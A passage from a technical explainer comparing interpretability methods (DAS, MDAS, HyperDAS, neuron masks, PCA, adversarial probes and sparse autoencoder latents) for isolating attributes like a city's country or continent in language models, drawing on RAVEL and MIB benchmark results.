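Another pair of cities, at $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, would tilt the direction the other way and cancel the error. But these would be a French city where people speak Japanese and a Japanese city where people speak French, and real data contain few of those.

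Huang and colleagues therefore added the other attributes to the loss. In the notation of the scores, with $n$ attributes and target $A$,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{multi}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{ans}(x_A,x'),\,A_{E'}\big)+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{ans}(x_B,x'),\,B_E\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the patched model's prediction and the intended answer. The two terms correspond to Cause and Isolation, with the same weights as in the Disentangle score. Training DAS with this loss gives multi-task DAS (MDAS), and training a mask with it gives multi-task DBM (MDBM). In the two-neuron example, if confidence in "French" depends on $b$ in the same way that confidence in "Japan" depends on $-a$, the best result moves to $(-1.58,1.58)$, and both answers are right.

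The multi-task loss also improves the mask in the three-latent example. With only the country prompt, the penalty alone lowered the French latent's switch, $\theta_3$. If the loss includes a language prompt that the model answers with "French" with probability $\sigma(f_3)$, the same update moves $\theta_3$ to −0.48 instead of −0.1. Huang and colleagues found that multi-task masks generally did better without a sparsity penalty, because the loss already discourages patching coordinates that other attributes depend on. The multi-task loss raised DAS's average score by 3.6 points on unseen entities and 8.3 points on unseen templates.

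The same method name can refer to different training setups in different papers. Chaudhary and Geiger call their methods DAS and DBM, but their training data include prompts about the attribute that should stay the same. This makes their methods closer to MDAS and MDBM than to the single-task methods in the original RAVEL paper.

### Principal components and adversarial probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the hidden vectors vary along them. The resulting rotation depends on the data but uses no labels. Huang and colleagues selected components with the same kind of classifier they used for the SAE. However many components they selected, these were largely the ones with the greatest variance. For most attributes, patching the largest number they tried gave the best score. Patching that many components resembles swapping the whole vector,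 and PCA's average score was within about a point of the whole-vector baseline. Directions of high variance evidently don't correspond to single attributes.

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) is a contest between a classifier and a subspace. The classifier tries to predict the attribute from the hidden vector after the $k$ directions in $W$ have dropped out, and training chooses $W$ to make this as difficult as possible:

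$$\min_{\theta}\max_{W}\sum_x \mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top(I-W^\top W)\,h(x),\,A_{E_x}\big).$$

If even the best linear classifier fails, $W$ contains everything about the attribute that such a classifier could use. Huang and colleagues then patch that subspace. The probe is trained on attribute labels rather than on the model's answers after an intervention, so it may remove information that the model doesn't use. Training is also slow, taking about an hour per 100 iterations with $k=128$.

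### What each method is given

The methods differ in what they learn from and in what they can select.

| Method | What the featurizer learns from | What the selection learns from | What it can patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | no training | no selection | everything at once |
| Neurons with DBM | no training | answers after patching, target attribute only | any set of neurons |
| Neurons with MDBM | no training | answers after patching, all attributes | any set of neurons |
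| PCA with classifier | hidden vectors, no labels | attribute labels | any set of principal components |
| SAE with classifier | hidden vectors, no labels | attribute labels | any set of dictionary directions |
| SAE with mask | hidden vectors, no labels | answers after patching | any set of dictionary directions |
| RLAP | attribute labels | no separate step | any linear subspace of size $k$ |
| DAS | answers after patching, target attribute only | no separate step | any linear subspace of size $k$ |
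| MDAS | answers after patching, all attributes | no separate step | any linear subspace of size $k$ |

Huang and colleagues list the supervision for PCA and the SAE as "none", which is true of the featurizers but not of the classifiers that select features from them. Masked neurons also have an advantage over SAE latents that is unrelated to the featurizer, because the neuron masks are trained on interventions and the latents' classifier isn't. A lower score for the SAE in that experiment could therefore come from the selection step.

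Chaudhary and Geiger call neurons the baseline and DAS the skyline, and they looked for layers where DAS did much better than neurons. If DAS did no better than neurons at some layer, one could conclude little from a tie between neurons and latents there, because there might be nothing left to improve. A large gap means that the model has directions that separate the attributes, and an SAE might have found them.

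For neurons, the DAS skyline is a true upper limit on performance on the training data, because any $k$ neurons span a $k$-dimensional subspace that DAS could in principle learn. SAE latents could in theory outperform DAS. Swapping them moves the hidden vector only along the selected dictionary directions, but the encoder's ReLU makes the distance a non-linear function of the hidden vectors, and a linear subspace can't reproduce every such change. Separately, a learned subspace may not be a reasonable standard, since DAS trains on the task it is scored on.

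### HyperDAS

MDAS needs a separate subspace for each attribute, and the experimenter has to pick the token to patch. HyperDAS, from Sun and colleagues, trains a second network to choose the subspace and the token. This network takes a description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", and has access to the language model's hidden vectors for the base and source prompts.

1. The second network, a transformer with eight blocks, combines these inputs into one vector $e$ that represents the attribute to patch.
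2. It uses $e$ to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, along with the option of leaving each base token alone. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it might pair "nna" with "Paris".
3. It computes another vector $u$ from $e$ and uses it to reflect a learned set of 128 perpendicular directions, through the matrix $I-2uu^\top/u^\top u$. A reflection keeps the directions perpendicular, so the network can produce a different subspace for each attribute by changing only $u$.
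4. It patches the resulting subspace at the chosen tokens, with the same formula as DAS.

The loss covers both the target attribute and the other attributes, as in MDAS. During training, the pairing in step 2 is a weighted blend of tokens, so the network could easily succeed without locating anything. An additional penalty discourages matching one source token with many base tokens, and at test time each token can have at most one partner.

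Sun and colleagues tested the method on Llama3-8B, with a separate network for each entity type. The separate networks' average Disentangle score was 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for MDAS. A single network for all five types scored 80.7%. The table gives the results of the separate networks as Cause / Isolation, in percent.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 |
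| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 |

These numbers aren't comparable with the original RAVEL results for Llama2-7B, because the language model is different and the dataset that Sun and colleagues describe has 20 of the 23 attributes. It leaves out a verb's definition, a verb's pronunciation and an occupation's gender bias.

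Training HyperDAS on the country attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training MDAS, although HyperDAS needs less memory when one network covers every attribute. HyperDAS is also more flexible, so it has more ways to produce the right answer without finding where the model stores the attribute. For city names of three tokens, it mostly took the information from the last token of the source name and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name. If it had found where the model stores the country, one would expect it to read and write at the same token position.

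Sun and colleagues tested this with a version that treats the base and source prompts symmetrically. It averaged only 76.9%, barely above MDAS. Most of the drop came from verbs, where the Disentangle score fell from 96% to 63%. On cities the symmetric version scored 84%, slightly more than the standard one and well above the 67% for MDAS, so the improvement there doesn't depend on reading from one token and writing to another. It does depend on the subspace, because when they removed the subspace and let the network swap whole vectors at the tokens it chose, the network learned to change almost nothing on cities, with a Cause score of 0.8% and an Isolation score of 97.4%.

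## What did the first tests of sparse autoencoders find?

Two studies from 2024 were the first to test whether SAE latents separate an entity's attributes. Huang and colleagues tested an SAE, among other methods, on Llama2-7B, and its latents scored below masked neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger then compared four public SAEs on GPT-2 small. The best one roughly tied with neurons, and the other three did worse. Both results are dated, because the SAEs are early and the language models are from 2023 and 2019.

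### Latents and neurons in Llama2-7B

For each entity type, Huang and colleagues sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set. They trained the SAE on the hidden vectors where they would later intervene, at the last token of the entity's name, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other four types. This SAE was specialized, unlike those trained on general text. It was also large for its data, with 16,384 latents, about 134 million weights, and only six training vectors per latent.

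At most 400 of the 800 cities in the test were training cities in the Entity setting, so the SAE had about 40 latents per city. With that many latents, an SAE could give single cities their own latents, which is the useless dictionary from the example with Paris and Tokyo. Huang and colleagues don't examine whether this happened.

The table gives the Disentangle score of every method in percent, averaged over the five entity types. Each number comes from a single run.

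| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe (RLAP) | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask (DBM) | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask (MDBM) | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that methods trained on the outcomes of interventions do well and that unsupervised featurizers struggle. They note that this agrees with earlier work on how hard it is to learn separate factors without supervision. But the SAE's average score is about the same as the score with no intervention on the model. The results for single attributes, listed below for unseen cities as Cause / Isolation, are more informative.

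| Target | SAE | Neuron mask | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 / 40.4 | 70.6 / 44.8 | 65.6 / 82.7 |
| Continent | 15.2 / 82.5 | 70.0 / 65.9 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 / 91.8 | 54.3 / 42.9 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 / 92.1 | 59.8 / 45.1 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 / 93.3 | 57.0 / 44.9 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
| Timezone | 13.6 / 91.1 | 54.0 / 72.2 | 62.4 / 92.9 |

For five of the six attributes, patching the selected latents left the city's attributes mostly unchanged. For country, it usually changed the country but also most of the other attributes. Verbs showed the same split. The latents for past tense had a Cause score of 87.3% and an Isolation score of 15.4%, while those for pronunciation had 3.0% and 85.4%.

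This all-or-nothing pattern is probably a side effect of how Huang and colleagues chose the number of latents. For each attribute, they report the pair of Cause and Isolation scores with the highest average. If patching more latents raises Cause about as fast as it lowers Isolation, the average is nearly the same for any number of latents, and a small difference can determine whether the reported scores come from patching very few latents or very many.

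Neurons scored 4 points higher than latents on cities (56.8 to 52.8), entirely because of continent and timezone. The two were within 3 points on country and language, and latents did better on latitude and longitude. The neuron mask for continent partly succeeded, with both scores well above one half. The other neuron masks, except the one for timezone, improved one score as the other fell, much as the latents did.

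### What the Llama2-7B comparison can't settle

The SAE scored about 3 points lower than masked neurons, which could be due to the latents or to the classifier that selected them. The study did not test a mask over latents or a classifier over neurons, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

PCA used the same classifier as the SAE, and the SAE scored 9 points higher on unseen entities. This is weaker evidence for latents than it looks, because PCA's best selections came close to swapping the whole vector, which scores lower in this test than leaving it unchanged. The SAE outscored PCA just by leaving the vector mostly unchanged.

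Reconstruction error can't have contributed much to the SAE's low scores on cities. When the target was longitude, the model still gave the right answer for the other attributes 93.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% accuracy on city prompts with no intervention. The same can't be said for occupations, where patching did damage without transferring much. The latents for a job's duties changed the duties in only 4.0% of cases, yet the other attributes kept their values in only 68.9%. The SAE's average for occupations was 41.1, about 7 points below the score for doing nothing.

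Some low scores aren't due to the SAE. No method, not even PCA with most of the vector's variance swapped, changed the birth year of an unseen laureate more than 2.3% of the time, so this fact evidently can't be changed at the last token of the name at layer 7. MDAS also did poorly on unseen verbs. Its average Cause score was 8.8%, against 52.3% for ordinary DAS, and its Disentangle score was 49.5, barely above the SAE's 48.1. On unseen cities, its Disentangle score was 73.4. Its overall score of 60.1 averages a fairly good result on cities, middling ones on laureates, objects and occupations, and almost no success on verbs.

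### What MDAS showed about the model

Because MDAS separated attributes best, Huang and colleagues also used it to study how Llama2-7B stores facts about cities. They measured how often patching the subspace for one attribute also changed each of the others. With ordinary DAS, patching the subspace for almost any attribute often changed the continent and timezone too. Patching the continent subspace, for example, changed the timezone 62% of the time. Some of this overlap comes from the wording of the answers, since most timezones begin with the name of a continent, as in "Europe/Paris".

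MDAS removed most of these side effects and could separate language from continent, but it couldn't fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Its multi-task loss also trained the language subspace to leave other attributes, including country, unchanged, and the resulting subspace often failed to change the language. The Cause score for language fell from 74.0% with DAS to 51.7% with MDAS on unseen cities, and from 54.0% to 20.0% on unseen templates. In both settings, this was the largest fall of any city attribute.

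Country and language were probably hard to separate for a different reason than latitude and longitude. A city's country nearly determines its language, so the model could store one and derive the other, or store both in one place with little loss. But knowing a city's latitude barely narrows down its longitude, and Huang and colleagues call these two the least correlated of the pairs they discuss. Their answers do have the same form. Perhaps the model stores a city's position as a unit and selects the coordinate later, but these experiments don't test that.

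Separation also depends on the layer. Huang and colleagues followed the MDAS subspace for country through the network on unseen cities:

1. In the early layers, Cause was low, because a subspace learned from the training cities didn't work for new ones.
2. From layer 8, Cause was fairly high, but Isolation was only about 0.5.
3. Between layers 8 and 16, Isolation rose to about 0.8, and the Disentangle score peaked at layer 16.

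They take this as evidence that the model gradually disentangles the attributes. The same results could also arise if the layers after 8 use the country to work out the continent or the language. A change made at layer 8 would then spread to those answers, whereas a change at layer 16 might come too late to affect them. In that case, the later layers would be finishing the computation of attributes that depend on the country, rather than separating attributes that were mixed together.

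The choice of layer limits how well any featurizer can score. The trend concerns one attribute of one entity type, so we can't tell from it whether layer 7 was a good layer for testing the other four types.

### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask for every set of coordinates, including neurons, the latents of each SAE and the rotated coordinates of DAS, so that the method of selection no longer differed between them. Karvonen and colleagues later followed them in using trained masks for SAEBench.

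The test was much narrower, though, covering only two attributes, country and continent, for 40 cities. Chaudhary and Geiger used 70% of the 1,600 interventions per target for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. They split the interventions at random rather than by city, so the final test had no unseen cities. They did this to give the SAEs the best chance.

The four SAEs differ in how their makers trained them:

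- The Bloom SAE, by Joseph Bloom, has the standard design.
- The OpenAI SAE is a top-k SAE. It keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the maximum number of active latents directly.
- The first Apollo SAE, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is "end-to-end" (e2e). Its loss also penalises changes in the language model's output probabilities when the reconstruction replaces the original vector.
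- The second Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) has that penalty and one more, for changes in the hidden vectors of later, or downstream, layers.

DAS scored about 95% in the first seven layers, so the model has linear subspaces that separate the two attributes there. Its score fell in later layers because the model moves information about the city to other tokens. Chaudhary and Geiger give detailed results for layers 1 and 5, two of the three layers with Apollo SAEs.

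In the table below, the first number in each pair is the result when country is the target, and the second is the result when continent is the target. "Knowledge" is the percentage of prompts the model still answers correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden vector without any swaps. "Loss" is the squared reconstruction error.

| Coordinates | Layer 1: score | Loss | Knowledge | Layer 5: score | Loss | Knowledge |
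|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 0 | 100 | 73 / 72 | 0 | 100 |
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 0 | 100 | 94 / 96 | 0 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 152 / 158 | 95 / 95 | 70 / 70 | 644 / 652 | 88 / 90 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 551 / 516 | 56 / 47 | 64 / 62 | 937 / 1,044 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 54 / 52 | 2,246 / 2,307 | 67 / 35 | 44 / 40 | 2,383 / 2,576 | 84 / 76 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 59 / 57 | 2,130 / 2,123 | 1 / 0 | 44 / 39 | 2,354 / 2,318 | 83 / 61 |

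The Apollo losses here come from the paper's appendix. The main table for layer 1 repeats two losses from layer 5, and the main table for layer 5 seems to have the headings of its two Apollo columns swapped. The two Apollo SAEs score within a point of each other at layer 5, so the swap would make little difference to the results.

Chaudhary and Geiger write that the OpenAI SAE matches the neuron baseline but doesn't exceed it. The SAE scores slightly higher at layer 1, with 73 on both targets against the baseline's 71 and 72, and slightly lower at layer 5. With 320 test interventions per target, differences this small could easily be noise, so "matches" is a fair summary of the two layers together.

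### How much knowledge survives reconstruction

At layer 1, substituting the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, with no latents changed, removed about half of the model's knowledge of these cities. The OpenAI SAE's reconstruction removed only 5%. A mask can't score well when the reconstruction has already lost the answer, so some of these low scores reflect how poorly the SAE reconstructs the vector, regardless of what its latents represent.

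The size of the reconstruction error did not reliably predict how much knowledge the model lost, though. At layer 5, the first Apollo SAE had about two and a half times the Bloom SAE's reconstruction loss but preserved a similar amount of knowledge. At layer 9, its loss was over 5,000, more than twice the OpenAI SAE's, but the model still answered 95% of both sets of prompts correctly, compared with 91% and 96% with the OpenAI SAE. This is the hoped-for benefit of end-to-end training, which penalises errors according to their effect on the model's output, but Chaudhary and Geiger call their evidence for it weak.

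In an extreme case, the Bloom SAE's loss at the last layer was about 850,000, yet the model answered everything correctly. The model gives its answer at a later token than the city, and no information can pass between tokens after the last layer, so the vector at the city can't affect the answer. The knowledge score at that layer would be perfect even if the SAE returned random numbers.

Lost knowledge doesn't explain every low score. When country was the target at layer 5, the first Apollo SAE preserved more knowledge than the Bloom SAE (84% against 77%) but had a Disentangle score 20 points lower.

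The results for the second Apollo SAE at layer 1 are hard to believe. It left the model with 1% and 0% of its knowledge, yet with the masks in place the model gave the intended country 86% of the time when country was the target and 82% when continent was. Swapping some latents between two useless reconstructions shouldn't let the model recall the facts. There may be a mistake in one of the two measurements, most likely the one for knowledge, since the same SAE gave normal results at layers 5 and 9.

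### Whether neurons and latents separated the two attributes

The separate Cause and Isolation scores for neurons and the OpenAI SAE give a different impression from their combined score of about 72, which looks like a partial success.

| Layer and target | Neurons | OpenAI SAE | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, country | 96 / 46 | 95 / 51 | 94 / 93 |
| Layer 1, continent | 48 / 97 | 49 / 97 | 94 / 99 |
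| Layer 5, country | 97 / 49 | 88 / 53 | 98 / 91 |
| Layer 5, continent | 46 / 98 | 48 / 91 | 93 / 99 |

With neurons and OpenAI latents, the country is right about nine times in ten or more, and the continent is right about half the time, whichever of them is the target. We would see this if the masks for country swapped nearly everything and the masks for continent swapped nearly nothing, because in both cases the continent would be right only when the two cities share a continent. Since 48% of the city pairs do, the score would be 74, minus a little for the model's errors.

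Chaudhary and Geiger don't interpret their numbers this way, but the masks fit this interpretation. At layer 1, the country mask patched 89% of the neurons and the continent mask patched 12%. Of the active OpenAI latents, the country mask patched about 71% and the continent mask about 32%. The eight continent accuracies also all lie between 46% and 53%, across two layers, two targets and two very different sets of coordinates. If the masks had partly separated the attributes, there would be no reason for the accuracies to be so similar.

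The paper checks this with dotted lines for an empty intervention, but it doesn't print their values. An empty intervention is the right comparison for the continent target but is too easy to beat for the country target. Doing nothing gives the intended country only when the two cities share a country, which can't happen more often than sharing a continent. Swapping everything is therefore the stronger trivial strategy for the country target, and the paper doesn't plot a line for it. A neuron score of 71 could be well above the dotted line for country without any separation of the attributes.

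The list of cities could resolve this question. For 48% of pairs to share a continent, at least 48% of the cities, or about 20 of the 40, must be on the same one. That is plausible, since many cities that have single-token names and whose facts GPT-2 small recalls well are likely to be American.

An intervention can use a large mask without swapping everything that matters. DAS patched 76% of its rotated coordinates for country at layer 1 and still kept the continent 93% of the time. When country was the target, the OpenAI latents kept the continent 4 or 5 percentage points more often than neurons did, which could be a slight separation or chance.

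If the interpretation is right, neurons and the OpenAI SAE both failed, so their tie can't show which is the better set of coordinates. The gap to DAS is unaffected, because no trivial strategy gets both attributes right more than 90% of the time when half of the pairs differ in continent. But the ranking of the SAEs becomes less informative. Chaudhary and Geiger cautiously suggest that their results track improvements in SAE design, since the top-k SAE ranked first. But that SAE also had the lowest reconstruction loss at both layers, and an SAE that copies the vector well can score 70 on this test without a single latent for country or continent.

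## How do latents fare when the test covers other causal variables?

The 2024 studies by Huang and colleagues and by Chaudhary and Geiger tested facts about entities, most of which a model can recall. A model has to work out other things from the prompt, such as which option in a multiple-choice question is correct or whether a sum involves a carry. The causal variable localization track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers both recalled facts and computed quantities, and uses newer language models than those two studies. SAE latents scored close to neurons on some variables and well below them on others, and they almost always scored lower than DAS.

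### How the track works

Every task in the track comes with a causal model, a short program that might describe how the language model reaches its answer. The program's intermediate results are the causal variables. For two-digit addition, the program is the method taught in school, and the variable to find is the carry. Suppose the base prompt asks for 17 + 25 and the source prompt for 30 + 47.

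1. For the base, the program adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down 2 and carries 1. The tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 42.
2. For the source, the program adds 0 and 7 to get 7 and carries 0. The answer is 77.
3. The experimenter runs the program on the base again but sets the carry to 0, its value in the source. The ones digit is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the intended answer is 32.
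4. The experimenter makes the matching change in the language model, by patching the coordinates that supposedly hold the carry. The intervention succeeds if the model answers 32.

An intervention that changes nothing gives 42, and one that transfers everything about the source gives 77, so neither shortcut works for this pair.

BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), a call for entries to a competition based on MIB, requires entrants to submit an invertible featurizer, a script that sets the token positions, and the indices of the coordinates to patch. An SAE qualifies as invertible only because Mueller and colleagues add its reconstruction error back after patching.

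The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of test pairs for which the patched language model and the altered program give the same answer. With $b$ for the base, $s$ for the source, $X$ for the causal variable, $\Pi$ for the patched coordinates and $N$ for the number of pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1N\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{LM}_{\Pi\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathrm{Program}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

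Mueller and colleagues report the average score over layers and the score at the best layer. If a model represents a variable in only a few of its layers, the average will be low for any method. The best layer's score is a better measure of whether a method can find the variable at all, although taking the highest of many scores also favours those that are high by chance.

A low score is harder to interpret here than in the original RAVEL test, because the program may be wrong. A language model that adds numbers in some other way may not compute a carry.

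A fairly high score can also be poor evidence that a method has found the causal variable. If the source sum carries a 1 as well, the intended answer to 17 + 25 is still 42, so an intervention that has no effect counts as a success. *PLOT* (2026) criticises MIB and earlier studies for mixing such pairs with pairs in which the answer should change, because a method that finds nothing can still get a high average. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, patching random subspaces scored 26% on the carry and 33% on the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, which gives an idea of the size of this effect.

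### Country, continent and language

MIB's version of RAVEL keeps only cities and three of their attributes. The program looks up all three and outputs the one requested in the prompt, so changing the country should affect only answers about the country. Half of the base prompts are about the targeted attribute, so doing nothing and swapping everything should each score about 50%, as on the Disentangle scale, or more if many pairs of cities share an attribute.

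The language models are Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. The SAEs come from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Mueller and colleagues trained binary masks on neurons, latents and principal components in the same way. The table gives their results in percent, as reprinted by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Each cell gives the average over layers, with the best layer's result in parentheses.

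| Coordinates | Gemma-2: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
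| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |

At the best layers of Gemma-2, latents scored 1 point higher than neurons on continent and language but 9 points lower on country. On Llama-3.1, they scored 8 points lower on continent, 7 on language and 2 on country. Averaged over layers, latents scored 1 to 4 points lower than neurons on all three attributes in both models.

The test set has 1,000 items, so a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Differences of a point or two in a single cell could easily be noise. The overall deficit is harder to dismiss as noise because the averages all differ in the same direction, though the six columns aren't independent.

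Latents sometimes score no better than the trivial intervention of swapping the whole vector. On country in Gemma-2, swapping the whole vector scored 57%, latents 56% and neurons 65%. On language in Llama-3.1, the scores were 57%, 57% and 64%. There is no sign that latents separated anything in these two cases. They did best on continent, where they beat the whole vector by 10 points in both models. At the best layers, DAS still beat latents by 7 to 13 points in all six columns.

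Principal components did slightly worse than latents on this task. Their averages were 1 to 3 points lower in every column, and their best-layer score was higher only for continent in Llama-3.1. This order doesn't hold for every task in the track, so a general ranking of PCA and SAEs would be misleading.

### The position of the right answer

Two of MIB's other tasks are multiple-choice tests. In MCQA, the prompt contains the answer. It might state that coconuts are brown, ask what colour they are, and list four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown in second place. ARC uses grade-school science questions in the same format, so the model also needs some knowledge. The SAE results are for ARC's easier questions.

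The program for both tasks finds the position of the right option and then outputs the label at that position, so the two variables to look for are the position and the label. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, the source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. Patching the position should make the model answer the coconut question with A, the fourth label in that question's list, while patching the label should make it answer D.

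The table gives the results for the position in the same format as before, with random subspaces for comparison.

| Coordinates | MCQA: Gemma-2 | MCQA: Llama-3.1 | ARC: Gemma-2 | ARC: Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 33 (33) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
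| SAE latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |

At the best layers, latents scored 8 to 19 points lower than neurons and 9 to 16 points lower than principal components. MCQA has only 110 training examples and 50 in each of its two test sets, but the gaps are as large on ARC, which has over a thousand questions in each test set.

More surprisingly, the latents' best layer was worse than the whole vector's in all four columns. Perhaps the whole vector does well on this variable because, at some layers, the last token of the prompt already holds the position but not yet the label. Masks over neurons or principal components can replace the whole vector by switching everything on, and they scored higher than it in every column. A mask over latents can't do this because the reconstruction error always stays at its base value, so if the SAE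 reconstructs the position poorly, no choice of latents will transfer it.

The results for the label fit this explanation. Late in the network, the vector at the last token contains the answer the model is about to give, so swapping the whole vector there transfers the source's label. The whole vector scored 100% at its best layer in both models on both tasks, and neurons scored 99% or 100%. Latents reached 99% on MCQA in Llama-3.1, but only 90% in Gemma-2, and 89% and 94% on ARC. Since the test requires no separation at the best layer, the shortfalls of 6 to 11 points must come from information that the latents lack or from masks that left out some of the latents they needed.

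A learned subspace for the position seems to hold something more general than the letters it was trained on. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tests subspaces for Gemma-2 on questions with other kinds of labels, without retraining. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every learned subspace scored 100%. When only the source question had digit labels, the model moved to the source's position in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the base question had digit labels, it did so in only 45% to 49% of pairs, although it answered 95% of such questions correctly without intervention. The model must therefore use something besides this subspace when the labels are digits.

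### The carry and the indirect object

The advantage of DAS on addition depends on the language model. The scores for the carry are below, again given as the layer average and the best layer.

| Coordinates | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
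| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

On Gemma-2, every average is within 7 points of the random subspace's. DAS did no better than swapping the whole vector at its best layer, and it did worse than latents, which tied with neurons and principal components. The intended answer is always one of two sums, 42 or 32 in the example, so guessing between them would score 50%, and none of these methods did that well on Gemma-2. The tie between latents and neurons on this model is therefore weak evidence, because no method found the variable.

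On Llama-3.1, DAS found at least part of the carry, and latents scored 3 points lower than neurons at the best layer and 9 points lower on average. The two models may add numbers differently, or the carry in Gemma-2 may be at a layer or token where these methods don't isolate it.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* warns that different versions of the MIB paper report different arithmetic results. The scores above are from the version that could be reproduced with Mueller and colleagues' released code.

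The track also includes indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Mueller and colleagues' table for this task has no SAE results, so it can't be used to compare SAEs with neurons. They also give no SAE results for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the smallest model in the multiple-choice tests.

### Submissions to the 2025 shared task

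In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition for new methods on MIB. Only one team entered the causal variable track. It submitted two variants of DAS, neither of which used an SAE.

The variant that Arad and colleagues call Nonlinear adds a small neural network to the stage at which DAS combines the base and source coordinates. With $x$ for the vector that enters this network, it computes

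$$h=\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x),\qquad \hat x=\tanh(W_d h).$$

GeLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the matrices $W_u$ and $W_d$ along with the rest of the featurizer. The network is meant to combine information that no single direction in the original vector separates. The other variant, Orthogonal, leaves out the matrices and GeLU but keeps the tanh.

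On RAVEL, the team submitted results for Llama-3.1 only, and both variants clearly beat DAS.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Orthogonal | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Nonlinear | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The largest improvement was on country, where Orthogonal raised the best layer's score by 15 points. The improvements on MCQA were smaller because DAS had less room to improve. Nonlinear raised the average for the position from 77 to 81 in Llama-3.1 and from 78 to 81 in Qwen-2.5. Orthogonal matched DAS on the position in Qwen-2.5. On the carry in Llama-3.1, Orthogonal scored 53 (65) and DAS scored 54 (65).

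A non-linear featurizer may be flexible enough to construct the variable itself instead of finding it in the language model. Arad and colleagues raise this concern and call for further checks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that accuracy on a simple equality task declined at some layers with linear maps but not with non-linear ones.

The concern may apply less to Nonlinear than its name suggests, because Arad and colleagues write that the extra network is active only during training. If so, the test intervention is an ordinary swap within a linear subspace, and the extra network only helped training find a better subspace. The published DAS scores would then underestimate what linear subspaces can do on RAVEL. At the best layers on Llama-3.1, latents trail the best submission by 17 points on continent and by 22 on both country and language. They trail DAS by 11 points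 on continent, 7 on country and 13 on language.

### Newer results without labels and with fewer labels

A 2026 result suggests that a featurizer can do much better than these SAEs without learning from labels. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and learns a few directions of variation within each. Every region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a matrix $W_k$ whose columns are its local directions. The method approximates a hidden vector as

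$$x\approx\sum_k R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k+W_k z_k(x)\big),$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ belongs to region $k$, and $z_k(x)$ gives its position along the local directions. An SAE latent has the same direction wherever it is active, whereas these local directions apply only within their own region. Shafran and colleagues trained masks over these coordinates with the method that Mueller and colleagues used for latents. Their results are below, in percent. The baseline scores they print differ by up to two points from those above.

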